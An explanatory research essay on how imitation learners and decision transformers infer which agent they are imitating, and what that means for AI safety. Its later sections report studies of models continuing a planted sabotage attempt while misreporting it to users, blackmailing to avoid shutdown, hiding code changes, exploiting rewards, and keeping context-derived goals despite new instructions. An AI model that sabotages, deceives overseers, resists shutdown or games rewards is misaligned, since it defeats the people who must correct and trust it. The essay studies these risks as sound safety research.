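P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

They differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the evidence from the action itself. An imitator should learn from what its actions lead to, and not from having chosen them. (If it finds a frog, the first formula gives both boxes a weight of zero, because no recording contains a frog. The second correctly puts the prize in the other box.)

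The error can persist over many steps. In another of Ortega and colleagues' examples, a gambling machine has five arms. The best arm pays 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. Suppose the imitator starts by pulling arm 3, which has a 20 per cent chance of being the best. The formulas then give these probabilities that arm 3 is the best:

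| Result of the pull | Pull counted as the expert's | Pull counted as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 3 pays | 82% | 43% |
| Arm 3 doesn't pay | 33% | 8% |

When the imitator counts its own pull as the expert's, arm 3 looks better even after a loss, because the imagined expert's choice is stronger evidence for the arm than the loss is against it. In two of Ortega and colleagues' three sample runs with this imitator, it settled on a wrong arm. In one of those two, it pulled that arm 19 times out of 20 and won only 5 times. In the three runs that treated pulls as interventions, the imitator was mostly pulling the best arm by the end. Six runs are only an illustration, but the table shows why the first kind of imitator gets stuck on a wrong arm.

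Language models can make the same mistake with facts. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess then becomes part of the model's context, where it looks like a statement by someone who knew the answer, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author.

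### When plain imitation is safe

Self-delusion requires a hidden fact that influences both the expert's actions and what happens next. Ortega and colleagues therefore say that plain imitation works if the recorded state contains everything relevant to the task and the expert's policy stays fixed. It also works reasonably well if the observations reveal the hidden fact. For example, if a label on each box showed its contents, the model's own choice would give it no further evidence about them.

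They also argue that choosing a goal or a return is itself an action. Suppose calm and stormy days are equally common. The recorded captains know the forecast, so they sail on calm days and earn 10, and stay in port on stormy days and earn 1. The recordings don't include the weather. If a user asks a decision transformer for a return of 10, it will always sail, because in the recordings that return occurred only on calm days. But the user's request is not evidence of calm weather, so the model will sail into a storm half the time.

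### When only the agent's identity is hidden

A mixture of policies is different from the boxes. The agent's identity is hidden and influences every action, so the mixture fails the strict condition for safe imitation. But if all the agents face the same environment, their identity doesn't affect how the environment responds to a given action.

Let w(π) be the posterior probability of policy π after some history, and p(a) the ideal forecast for action a. If an exact predictor samples a from this forecast, its posterior becomes w′(π) = w(π) π(a | s) / p(a). Averaging the new posterior over the actions it might take gives

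Σₐ p(a) w′(π) = Σₐ w(π) π(a | s) = w(π)

because each policy's action probabilities sum to one. On average, then, the model's own actions don't move its posterior.

In the example with the careful and noisy agents, the probability assigned to the careful agent starts at 0.33. The model acts correctly with probability 0.7, and a correct action raises the careful agent's probability to 0.43. The model makes a mistake with probability 0.3, and a mistake lowers the careful agent's probability to 0.11. The average is still 0.7 × 0.43 + 0.3 × 0.11 ≈ 0.33.

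The same holds for whole runs. Multiplying the model's action probabilities along a run gives Σ_π p(π) ∏ₖ π(aₖ | sₖ), which is also the probability of those actions if we draw one agent from the pool and let it play to the end. An exact predictor sampling from itself therefore reproduces the population of agents. If the runs are long enough, about a third look like the careful agent's and two thirds like the noisy agent's. Randomly sampled early moves shift the posterior toward one agent, and later moves are sampled using that posterior, so chance determines which agent the model ends up imitating.

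This doesn't give the model a false belief about the environment. When the model assigns a high probability to the noisy agent, it predicts more mistakes, and because it acts on that prediction, it makes them. But this result holds only if the agent's identity gives no information about the environment. For example, if a chess website pairs players of similar strength, a player's blunders in its recorded games are also evidence that the opponent is weak. A model trained on these games that blunders against a strong engine would therefore underestimate the engine, which is self-delusion again.

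The result also requires an exact predictor, whose forecasts form a martingale, meaning that their expected future value equals their present value. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 for this property by showing each one 50 coin flips, letting it generate more, and checking whether its average forecast drifted. Most of the models stayed within the expected range over 25 generated flips, but departures were more frequent over 100. With numbers from a normal distribution, most models failed even on short runs. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) replies that such failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but that a model's total prediction loss can still be close to the ideal. That reply is reasonable for forecasting but less reassuring for a model that acts, since small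 biases can accumulate when each output becomes the next input.

A similar test would work on a decision transformer and wouldn't require probing its activations. A researcher could train one on trajectories from the careful and noisy agents without a return-to-go, let it play many long runs, and count the right actions in each. If it identifies the policy, the runs should fall into two groups, around 90 and 60 per cent right. If it ignores the history, they should all be around 70 per cent right. A network that only copies its last action would produce streaks, but nothing would keep it in one group for a whole run.

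### What upsets the balance

Decision transformers don't always sample from their forecasts, and the result is different when a program always takes the likeliest action. With the careful and noisy agents, the right action is always the likeliest, so the model never makes a mistake. The posterior for the careful agent approaches 1, and the model plays better than that agent, which errs one time in ten.

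The same rule can also make the model worse than every agent in its data. Suppose a tenth of the recordings come from the careful agent and the rest from a careless agent. There are two possible actions, and the careless agent takes the wrong one 60 per cent of the time. The wrong action then has a probability of 55 per cent overall, so the model takes it. That lowers the careful agent's probability from 10 per cent to 2, which makes the wrong action even more likely at the next step. The model therefore takes the wrong action at every step, whereas if it sampled its actions, about a tenth of its runs would be careful.

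A disturbance from outside has a different effect, because the model never chose the action. If the model makes five right moves, a faulty motor turns the sixth into a mistake, and the executed move is logged like any other, the careful agent's probability falls from 0.79 to 0.49. The model then becomes more likely to make a mistake of its own. Bloom's forced detours in MemoryDT were disturbances of this kind. If faults spoil more than about one move in seven, the evidence for the noisy agent grows on average even while the model plays exactly like the careful one, so the model can't stay careful. An ideal predictor would allow for the faults if they had also occurred in its training data.

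*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on language models. The researchers gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They scored each update separately, so an incorrect earlier total didn't automatically make the new answer wrong.

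The more errors Sinha and colleagues inserted into the history, the less accurate the models became. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history but still got worse as the errors increased. The researchers suggest that the models drift towards a personality that makes errors, which is the behaviour we would expect if the models were identifying a policy. A simpler tendency to continue any pattern in the context would also explain the results. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) finds that inserted blocks of text can disrupt a model's running counter far more than its processing of single steps, which is another reason for caution.

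Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues also suspect that reinforcement learning had trained these models to produce successful answers rather than the most likely continuation. A history full of errors therefore doesn't have to lead to more errors, at least in a model that has had further training and can reason through each answer afresh.

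Ordinary prediction errors also upset the balance. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time at each step has only an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. In imitation learning, errors often become more frequent, because an error takes the model to a state that the expert rarely visited, where its next prediction is less reliable. Researchers call this compounding errors. In the worst case, one error ruins every later step. If each step has a small chance ε of the first error, the expected number of ruined steps in T steps is about εT²/2. With ε at one in a thousand and T at 100, that is 5 steps, compared with 0.1 if each error affected only its own step.

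Conditioning on a requested return can lead to poor choices even when the predictor is exact and the environment has no hidden information. Douglas and colleagues show this with a game in which a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Choosing diamonds all three times always wins, starting with hearts wins half the time regardless of the later choices, and every other sequence loses. If the recorded players chose at random, two thirds of the winners started with hearts, so a model asked for a win also starts with hearts two thirds of the time. It would do better to start with diamonds, because it would then keep choosing diamonds and win for certain. Its first move reflects how often random players lost after starting with diamonds because they later chose hearts, a mistake the model would not make. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

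### Committing to one agent or averaging over many

Ignoring the model's own past actions would keep them from skewing its predictions, but could also make it less likely to complete tasks that require many right actions in a row. In the careful-and-noisy example, treating every past action as an intervention would keep the probability of the careful agent at 0.33 for the whole run, so the model would never settle on one agent. It would still act correctly 70 per cent of the time on average, but would complete a task requiring ten right actions in a row in only 3 per cent of runs. A model that treats its own actions as evidence succeeds in 12 per cent, because in a third of its runs it comes to act like the careful agent.

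Robots can fail at a task when they don't commit to a plan. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied imitators that saw only the last two camera frames. Human demonstrators follow plans that two frames don't reveal, such as which of two nearby objects to reach for or how long to pause. In a simulated kitchen, the imitator would start towards a light switch, change course towards a knob and collide. When assembling furniture, it repeatedly lined up a table leg but never inserted it.

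Robot builders commonly avoid this by having the network predict a series of actions and the robot carry out several before the network gets a new observation. This commits the robot to a plan, but it reacts late when something goes wrong. Zeng and colleagues found that, with 16 to 20 frames of history in the furniture task, the imitator did best when it got a new observation after every action or two. The longer history apparently let it infer which plan it was already following. Most of that history came from its own behaviour, so it stayed coherent by using that behaviour as evidence.

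Averaging is better when the agents have the same aim and make different mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess transformers on games between players rated below a fixed limit, then tested them against the engine Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, which nearly always selects the most likely move, the models trained with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. Zhang and colleagues use "transcendence" to mean that a model plays better than everyone in its training data.

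With ordinary sampling, the model provably can't outperform the best expert if all the experts face the same distribution of situations and contribute equally. Its expected reward is then the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the highest of them. A low temperature turns the average into something like a majority vote. Suppose one player finds the best move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise makes blunder A, while another finds it equally often and otherwise makes blunder B. Averaging the two gives the best move a probability of 40 per cent and each blunder 30 per cent, so a low temperature favours the best move even though both players usually blunder.

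The vote works only if the players' errors differ. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions, and found the least variety in this model's training data and the most in the dataset limited to 1000. That fits their theory, although three datasets can't separate the effect of variety from that of other differences between stronger and weaker players. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, with much larger gains in a few positions.

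Policy identification should weaken this vote. If the history singles out one player, the forecast mostly reflects that player's habits, and choosing the most likely move removes only their occasional slips. A blunder the player makes most of the time would remain. Zhang and colleagues assume equally weighted experts in their proof and leave unequal, Bayesian weights to later work. Their chess results are easiest to explain if the network averages over many similar players, at least in the positions that matter most.

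Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways in which an imitator can surpass its sources, which they tested by training language models on facts about a fictional world:

- **Skill denoising** is the majority vote. With 100 simulated experts who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly when it always gave its likeliest answer. With ordinary sampling, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.
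- **Skill selection** means answering each question like the experts who know that subject. It works if experts write more about what they know than about what they don't. With enough specialists, the model was nearly perfect even when each knew 1 per cent of the facts.
- **Skill generalization** means combining knowledge that no single expert has. For questions that required linking facts from two specialists, the model was right 34 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a simple shortcut. Letting it write out the intermediate step raised this to over 60 per cent, but Abreu and colleagues note that this turns the task into skill selection.

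Skill selection is close to policy identification. In Abreu and colleagues' formula, the model weights each expert by the probability that the expert would have produced the input, which is a posterior over sources. The model can set these weights from the subject of a question alone, a shortcut that lets it select the right expert without recognising how anyone reasons. None of the three covers a wholly new skill. The experiments used artificial experts and fixed questions, so they don't test what happens when a model's own answers change the weights.

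### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy for self-delusion is to record what the expert knew. If the model's input includes the location of the prize, its own choice can't mislead it about where the prize is. But this requires knowing which facts mattered and supplying them at run time too. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) considers the harder case in which even the expert knows the hidden facts only partly and they change during the run. When only the agent's identity is missing, a label such as the player ratings in Maia-2 is easier to supply, and the user can then choose whom the model imitates.

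Ortega and colleagues propose correcting the model's actions during training, in a procedure they call counterfactual teaching:

1. The model predicts the expert's next action, then samples an action of its own and carries it out.
2. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what it would have done.
3. The loss penalizes the model for giving the expert's action a low probability.
4. The run continues from the model's action, and the expert's answer stays out of the history.

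The model's own actions in the history are now unrelated to the hidden fact, so the model learns to ignore them as evidence and to rely on their results. This training requires an expert who is available throughout. Recordings can't replace the expert, because they don't show what would have followed an action that the expert didn't take. Switching to another recording that begins with the model's action doesn't help, since the hidden fact may have been different in that recording. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem that more data can't solve.

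Counterfactual teaching would also stop the model from committing to a policy when doing so is useful. If a careful teacher gave the answers in a third of the training runs and a noisy teacher gave them in the rest, the model would learn that its own moves are not evidence of which teacher it has, and it would never settle into careful play. Training with a single good teacher would avoid this problem.

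The procedure resembles DAgger, an older method in which an expert supplies the correct actions for states the imitator has reached. DAgger is meant to reduce compounding errors and may do little about hidden plans. Zeng and colleagues ran three rounds of a similar method on the furniture task. The corrections fixed missed insertions, but the imitator still lined up parts endlessly when its teacher had hidden plans, because the corrections also followed hidden plans, which two frames didn't reveal.

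Douglas and colleagues instead retrain the model on its own games, which requires access to the environment but no expert. In the card game, each round of keeping only the wins and retraining doubles the odds of starting with diamonds, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1 and so on. They prove that repeating this leads to an optimal policy in a class of simple tasks, provided the model initially gives every action some probability. When a decision transformer moved first in noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

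One experiment tested self-delusion with a padlock of 15 switches, five of which had settings that only the recorded experts knew. Retraining cut the measure of delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, as the model mostly stopped predicting success without grounds for it. The share of padlocks opened rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, because the model still lacked the experts' settings for those five switches.

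Dropping past actions from the input is easier, and shortening the history has a similar effect. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced the effect of past errors, but this is practical only if the task doesn't depend on those turns. As in the copycat problem, the model may still be able to infer the actions from the states. If it can't, it also loses what it needs to continue a plan, as Zeng and colleagues' robots did with a two-frame history.

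## What does this imply for the safety of models that imitate agents?

If context influences which agent a model imitates, it also influences whether the model acts carefully or recklessly. Most research on this concerns language models, whose training text comes from many authors, much as replay data come from many policies.

### Language models as models of authors

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, was early to claim that a language model sometimes infers the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text so far, and that these inferences affect what it writes. The corresponding claims about a decision transformer are that its activations encode the policy that produced the trajectory and that its predictions depend on this encoding.

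Andreas tested both claims on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of statements A, a third believe a different set B, and the rest believe both. Each article lists ten statements by one author, and the training data doesn't label the author's type. He trained a recurrent network on 10,000 articles. A linear probe on its activations at the fifth token identified the author's type 98 per cent of the time.

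That is probably about as accurate as a probe could be. Suppose the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and each token is one statement. An ideal predictor then errs only when an author who believes both sets draws all of the first five statements from one set, so its accuracy is 1 − 1/3 × 2/32 = 97.9 per cent. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for A authors, it wrote like an A author 89 per cent of the time, so the network also used the information about author type in its activations.

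These authors are easy to tell apart, because a single B statement rules out an A author. For real language models, Andreas cites results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With a standard prompt, about 38 per cent of the answers were truthful. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58 per cent, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20 per cent. Neither prompt gave information about the test questions. But the Professor Smith prompt also described a wish to be truthful, so the models may partly have been following an instruction.

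### Can a bad history bring out a bad agent?

The first safety argument has four steps:

1. Agents in the training data differ, and one that has made a mistake or broken a rule is more likely than others to do so again.
2. A good predictor therefore treats misconduct in its context as a sign of more to come.
3. When the model acts, its context contains its own earlier actions, and sometimes another model's.
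4. One lapse therefore makes further lapses more likely, whatever caused it.

The first step doesn't hold for all data. People often notice a mistake and correct it, and a model trained on records of this should predict a correction after a mistake.

For ordinary errors, there is good evidence that models make more mistakes when the context already contains some. Besides the running-total experiment, Sinha and colleagues saw this effect in simulated household tasks and online shopping, and prompting the models to check their answers didn't fully remove it. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues put wrong answers into conversations, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. The performance of strong models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 38 per cent in mathematics and 40 per cent in coding. Repeating the mistake five times instead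 of once lowered performance by at least another 14 per cent.

It is less clear that the models were inferring a weak agent, because copying explains these results at least as well. The models often repeated the wrong answer in the prompt, and even a correct sample solution made them less likely to try a different approach. A user's wrong guess is also weak evidence of the assistant's competence.

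*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studied goals instead of errors. The researchers asked models to maximize a simulated fund's profits, while messages urged them to favour low-emission companies. Over 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal. The researchers then had the other models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same pressure on their own, generally drifted further. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the profit goal.

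Some of this drift may have little to do with inferring an agent, because the new model inherits a portfolio as well as a history. In a version where the goal changed partway through, most of the models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the shares that GPT-4o-mini had left them.

*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 297 scenarios in which a model works as a researcher inside an AI company. AISI tested four Claude models, and none sabotaged the research unprompted. In a second test, the models received a history of reasoning and actions that were already part of a sabotage attempt. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent, Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent and Opus 4.7 in none.

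This is the closest match to the argument because the history concerns misconduct and the models showed no misconduct without that history. In 65 per cent of the cases where Mythos Preview continued a sabotage attempt that included explicit reasoning about sabotage, what it told the user didn't match its reasoning. The models may behave differently in real deployments, though, because all four could distinguish the scenarios from ordinary use when asked.

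The best objection to this argument is that it describes a pure predictor, and developers can train a model to do something else. Nam and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on problems with wrong answers planted in the conversation. After a bad context, the resulting models performed 43 to 60 per cent better than models given the same training on clean conversations. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.1 also show that a bad history doesn't have to lead to more bad behaviour. But models from one company still ranged from 0 to 7 per cent, so developers can't assume that their usual training has removed the problem.

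### Why a capable model might perform badly

The second argument concerns models that are more capable than many of the agents in their training data. If such a model predicts what the agent in its context would do, and the context suggests a weak agent, it should give a weak agent's answer. This would not require any intent to hide its ability.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea for language models. It treats a prompt as an observation from which the model infers what probably produced it. If no plausible author could do a task at a superhuman level, the prompt won't elicit superhuman performance, even if the model is capable of it.

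They give an example from GPT-3.5. When they gave the model only a title promising a full solution to the AI alignment problem, it avoided offering one. When they presented the text as a technical report from ARC, a research group that works on the problem, the model appeared to make a real attempt. This is an anecdote about one model, which had already been trained beyond prediction.

If the argument is right, a test for dangerous abilities could miss them because its prompts suggest an ordinary author, and a user with a better prompt could find them later.

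However, a model may perform badly because it lacks the ability or because the context is confusing. Even the Professor Smith prompt left 42 per cent of the answers wrong. To show that the ability was already there, a researcher has to bring it out without teaching the model anything. Karvonen's chess intervention comes close to this, since adding a skill direction recovered much of the strength that the network lost after a random opening. Later reinforcement learning should also weaken the effect, because it rewards correct answers however weak the author seems.

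### What a very high request selects

A model that only imitates should at least avoid actions that the agents in its training data never took. Marks (2022) argues this in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* about decision transformers trained on human recordings. If nobody in the recordings knocks over a vase, the model is unlikely to do so, even if the reward doesn't depend on vases. Marks says the same of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend.

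This advantage depends on the recordings. Many decision transformers train on recordings of programs that were still learning, and those programs do many things that a careful person would avoid.

Someone replying to the essay pointed out a further problem. The people in the recordings keep away from the vase, so the model has no examples of how to act near it and could behave erratically if it gets there by accident. Marks agrees that unfamiliar situations are a concern, but notes that image and text generators usually produce normal-looking output even from nonsense prompts. I don't find this very reassuring, because a model could make a normal-looking movement beside the vase and still break it.

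The third argument is that asking for a very high return can undo the advantage of imitation. If ordinary agents almost never reach some score, but an agent that exploits a flaw in the reward often does, asking the model for that score makes it more likely to imitate the exploiter.

Suppose one recorded run in a thousand comes from an exploiter, which reaches the score half the time. If ordinary agents reach it once in a hundred runs, a request for it gives the exploiter a probability of about 5 per cent. If they reach it once in 100,000 runs, the probability is 98 per cent. (In a game of chance, a very high return may instead select lucky gambles.)

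Hubinger and colleagues use chess to make the same point about language models. An exceptionally strong game in 1990 almost certainly came from a great human player, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. They worry that a model asked for research far beyond current human ability would similarly predict the work of a powerful AI, possibly one that aims to deceive its readers.

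They argue that this could happen even if the training data contain no such AI, as long as the model assigns some probability to its existence. Suppose that probability is one in 1,000, and the user asks for something that people would produce only one time in 10,000. If the AI would certainly produce it, the odds are about ten to one that the AI is the author. Conditioning on a world with fewer AIs, for example after a war, can't reduce the risk below the probability that a deceptive AI already exists.

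That calculation assumes the AI would choose to produce exactly what the user asked about. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the danger is proportionally lower if this is less likely.

A simpler objection applies to decision transformers. If no recorded agent exploited the reward, the exploiter's prior probability is zero, and no request can select it. If the user requests a return higher than any recorded, the network's behaviour is undetermined. That behaviour may be bad in other ways, but the request doesn't specifically favour exploitation. The objection is weaker for a language model, which can describe agents it has never seen. With either kind of model, the user can ask for a good but ordinary result.

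### Adding the model's own runs to the data

A decision transformer that only imitates people may not improve much on the best of them. In online generative modelling, developers first train the model on recordings, then let it act and add its own runs to the training data, so it can discover new strategies, including exploits. Marks prefers requesting a return near the top of the recent range, such as the 95th percentile, because he expects new behaviour would then spread slowly enough for people to intervene.

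Marks used an example to argue that reward exploitation wouldn't take over immediately. Suppose one of the last 10,000 runs exploited the reward, and the user asks for a return in the top 5 per cent. Only one of the 500 runs in that range was an exploit, so an accurate imitator should exploit the reward about once in 500 runs.

The exploit would still spread quickly. If exploits always land in the top 5 per cent, the next 10,000 runs should contain about 20 of them, the following 10,000 about 400, and the 10,000 after that about 8,000. Marks also suggests always drawing half the data from the original human recordings. In this example, that reduces the growth from 20-fold to 10-fold but doesn't stop it, because exploits eventually fill the top 5 per cent. A reviewer would have to catch them in the first round or two.

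A user who asks for the highest return on record would have no such warning period, because after the first exploit, the run containing it is the only one that fits the request.

Marks proposed testing how exploits spread in gridworlds. In one, an agent should water tomatoes but can earn the same reward by putting a bucket on its head, which makes every tomato look watered. The experiment would record whether the agent starts doing this suddenly or hesitantly. He also suggested checking how long a model takes to find a known bug that gives unlimited points in the Atari game Qbert.

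### Goals that belong to the imitated agent

The fourth argument is that a network trained only to predict accurately can still act in a goal-directed way. Agents with goals adapt, so if someone blocks their usual route, they take another. A network that predicts such agents accurately has to reproduce this adaptation, as Kobayashi and colleagues' network did when it pursued new sequences of subgoals.

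The articles written by Andreas's encyclopedia network contradict each other, so the network as a whole has no consistent view of the facts. But each article reads as if it were written by someone who has one.

An imitated agent can do harm whether or not the network imitating it shares its goal. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to a person who sincerely tries to do exactly what a malicious superintelligence would do. Taking that person's advice would be unwise, even though the person is neither malicious nor superintelligent. Some people hope that decision transformers are safer than networks trained by reinforcement learning because a simulator has no preferences about what happens, but a lack of preferences would not rule out this kind of harm.

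The best objection is that goals a model takes only from its context should be easier to remove. Such a goal should disappear when the context changes, and nothing would lead the model to protect it.

Menon and colleagues tested something close to this by having models run the fund for profit for 15 steps, then rewriting the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, apparently because of their own history. Sonnet 4.5 mostly switched when it could reason first, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. So a goal that comes from the context can survive a direct instruction to drop it. Clearing the history would probably help, but not if training has made the same goal part of the model's usual character.

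### When training changes the character

Most of the experiments above changed only the context, not the weights. In the formula for the posterior, this changes the evidence about which agent is acting. Further training can instead change the prior probability of each agent, or the agents themselves.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that language models learn to simulate many characters from their pretraining text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a user talks to something like a character in a story. The proposal is about training, but it relies on the same kind of inference as policy identification, because each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

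Much of the interest in this idea comes from emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as code with security flaws, can make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. According to the persona selection model, the training examples are evidence that the Assistant is malicious. This account also fits a later finding about models that learned to cheat in training. When the training instructions explicitly called for cheating, the wider bad behaviour disappeared, presumably because cheating on request isn't evidence of malice.

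Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They trained six models on four harmful datasets, in 12 combinations, and had another model score the answers to 822 questions for malice from 0 to 100. Answers were more malicious when the question's activations in the original model were closer to those of the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, so the link is probably weaker for single questions. Rewriting the harmful content as code instead of advice, or the reverse, roughly halved the misbehaviour.

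They also compared training with two ways of changing the context, using four models and a broader set of questions.

| How the model became malicious | What changed | Average malice | Correlation with distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on insecure code | Weights | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| Instruction to act maliciously | Context | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight malicious answers in the prompt | Context | 17.5 | +0.43 |

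This is good evidence against the idea that bad training data simply switch the model to a generally evil character. But the averages combine very different results. With the malicious instruction, the correlation ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. The results are also consistent with narrower characters. Someone who gives reckless advice when asked for advice would behave worst on the questions closest to the training data, as these models did.

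If training can produce a bad character, it might also produce a good one. Anthropic had found that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of training to prevent this in Anthropic's Claude models. In one dataset, the model advises users who face ethical dilemmas of their own. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test.

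Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the misbehaviour by more than two thirds, although these texts too had little in common with the test. The researchers expected this to work partly because the material would improve the model's general picture of AI characters. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* concludes that teaching principles can be more effective than demonstrations alone, and that doing both seems to work best. The improvement came from training, so it doesn't test what a model infers from its context.

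Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models did. In July 2026, after the blackmail results had improved, Anthropic described agents that altered records or hid a code change in simulated deployments.

If training selected one whole character, we would expect improvements to carry over more widely than they do. *The Persona Selection Model* leaves open how complete its account is. I think character explains some of the transfer, but similarity to the training examples still matters a great deal.

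### How much carries over from toy models?

Bloom's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* argues for studying small agent simulators. Like language models, they are transformers that learn to predict the next item in a sequence, and developers can steer them or train them further. The first two safety arguments depend on little more than these similarities and data from agents of varying quality. In a gridworld, the researcher also knows exactly which agents produced the data and what each would do next.

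Unlike a language model, MemoryDT receives a requested return at every step, and this number strongly affects how random its predictions are. A prompt about Professor Smith is a much vaguer substitute. A behavioural clone, which receives no return, would therefore be a better model of ordinary text prediction.

MemoryDT also has only seven actions, while a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens. A few sentences can reveal an author's expertise, mood and purpose, but a few steps down a corridor reveal very little about the agent taking them. Language models may therefore identify agents faster than gridworld models do, but they also have many more cues they can rely on instead of identifying the agent.

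The most serious difference is that developers train deployed models further, using reinforcement learning to reward good answers. Training therefore no longer always favours the most likely continuation of the context. Hubinger and colleagues were themselves unsure whether models remain predictors after training on human feedback. Bloom proposed giving agent simulators a gridworld version of this training and looking at what changes inside them, which would address this objection directly.

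Toy models can show that a mechanism is possible and help researchers design tests for it, but researchers can't use them to estimate how often a deployed model will continue a sabotage attempt. AISI's small percentages are more informative about that than anything in MemoryDT, even though they don't reveal the mechanism.

### What developers could measure

Developers could start by testing whether a model only copies mistakes or infers a careless agent from them. They would give it four versions of the same history: one without errors, one with an error by the model, one with the same error by the user, and one in which the model makes the error and then corrects it. If the model only copies, it should repeat that particular error whoever made it. If it infers a careless agent, its own uncorrected error should also make it worse at unrelated tasks. The equivalent test for misconduct is whether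 a planted lie makes the model more likely to break some other rule.

Such tests need many runs, because misbehaviour may be rare. If a model never misbehaves in 100 independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be about 3 per cent.

The next step is to check whether the model represents the agent it has inferred. Researchers could train a probe on histories from known agents and apply it between the planted mistake and the model's response. If the model does represent the agent, the probe's output should predict the model's behaviour better than a count of past errors does, and changing the activations that the probe reads should change that behaviour. Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, which identifies patterns of activity that control character traits, is one possible starting point.

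A probe that works on one model may fail on another. Li and colleagues trained a model on bad medical advice, which made 4.5 per cent of its answers misaligned. Removing the direction in its activations that they associated with misalignment reduced this to 1.3 per cent. When they removed the corresponding direction from a model trained on insecure code, that model's rate of misaligned answers rose to 15.3 per cent.

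Labeling training data by source could make inference from the history less important. Hubinger and colleagues suggest inserting the source and date of each document at random points in the training text. A user could then request a reliable source, and a researcher could let the model fill in the label to see which source it has inferred. They saw a rough version of this when GPT-3.5 wrote an article about AI. It gave the author as "an AI writer" when asked at the end of the article, but gave a human name when asked at the beginning.

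The careful and noisy agents show how much a label could help. Without a label, a mistake after five right actions lowers the ideal forecast of a right action from 0.84 to 0.75. With a completely reliable "careful" label, the forecast stays at 0.90. If labels are wrong 1 per cent of the time, a "careful" label alone gives a 98 per cent probability that the agent is careful, but three mistakes in a row reduce this to 44 per cent. Labels therefore have to be very accurate to outweigh a long bad history.

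Filtering out the bad agents would also make them harder to select, but it could remove examples of recovery from mistakes. Nam and colleagues' results suggest keeping some errors in the context and training the model to answer correctly after them. A small experiment could compare four decision transformers, one trained on unlabelled recordings, one on labelled recordings, one on filtered recordings and one on recordings with added recoveries. The same mistake would be planted in each model's history.
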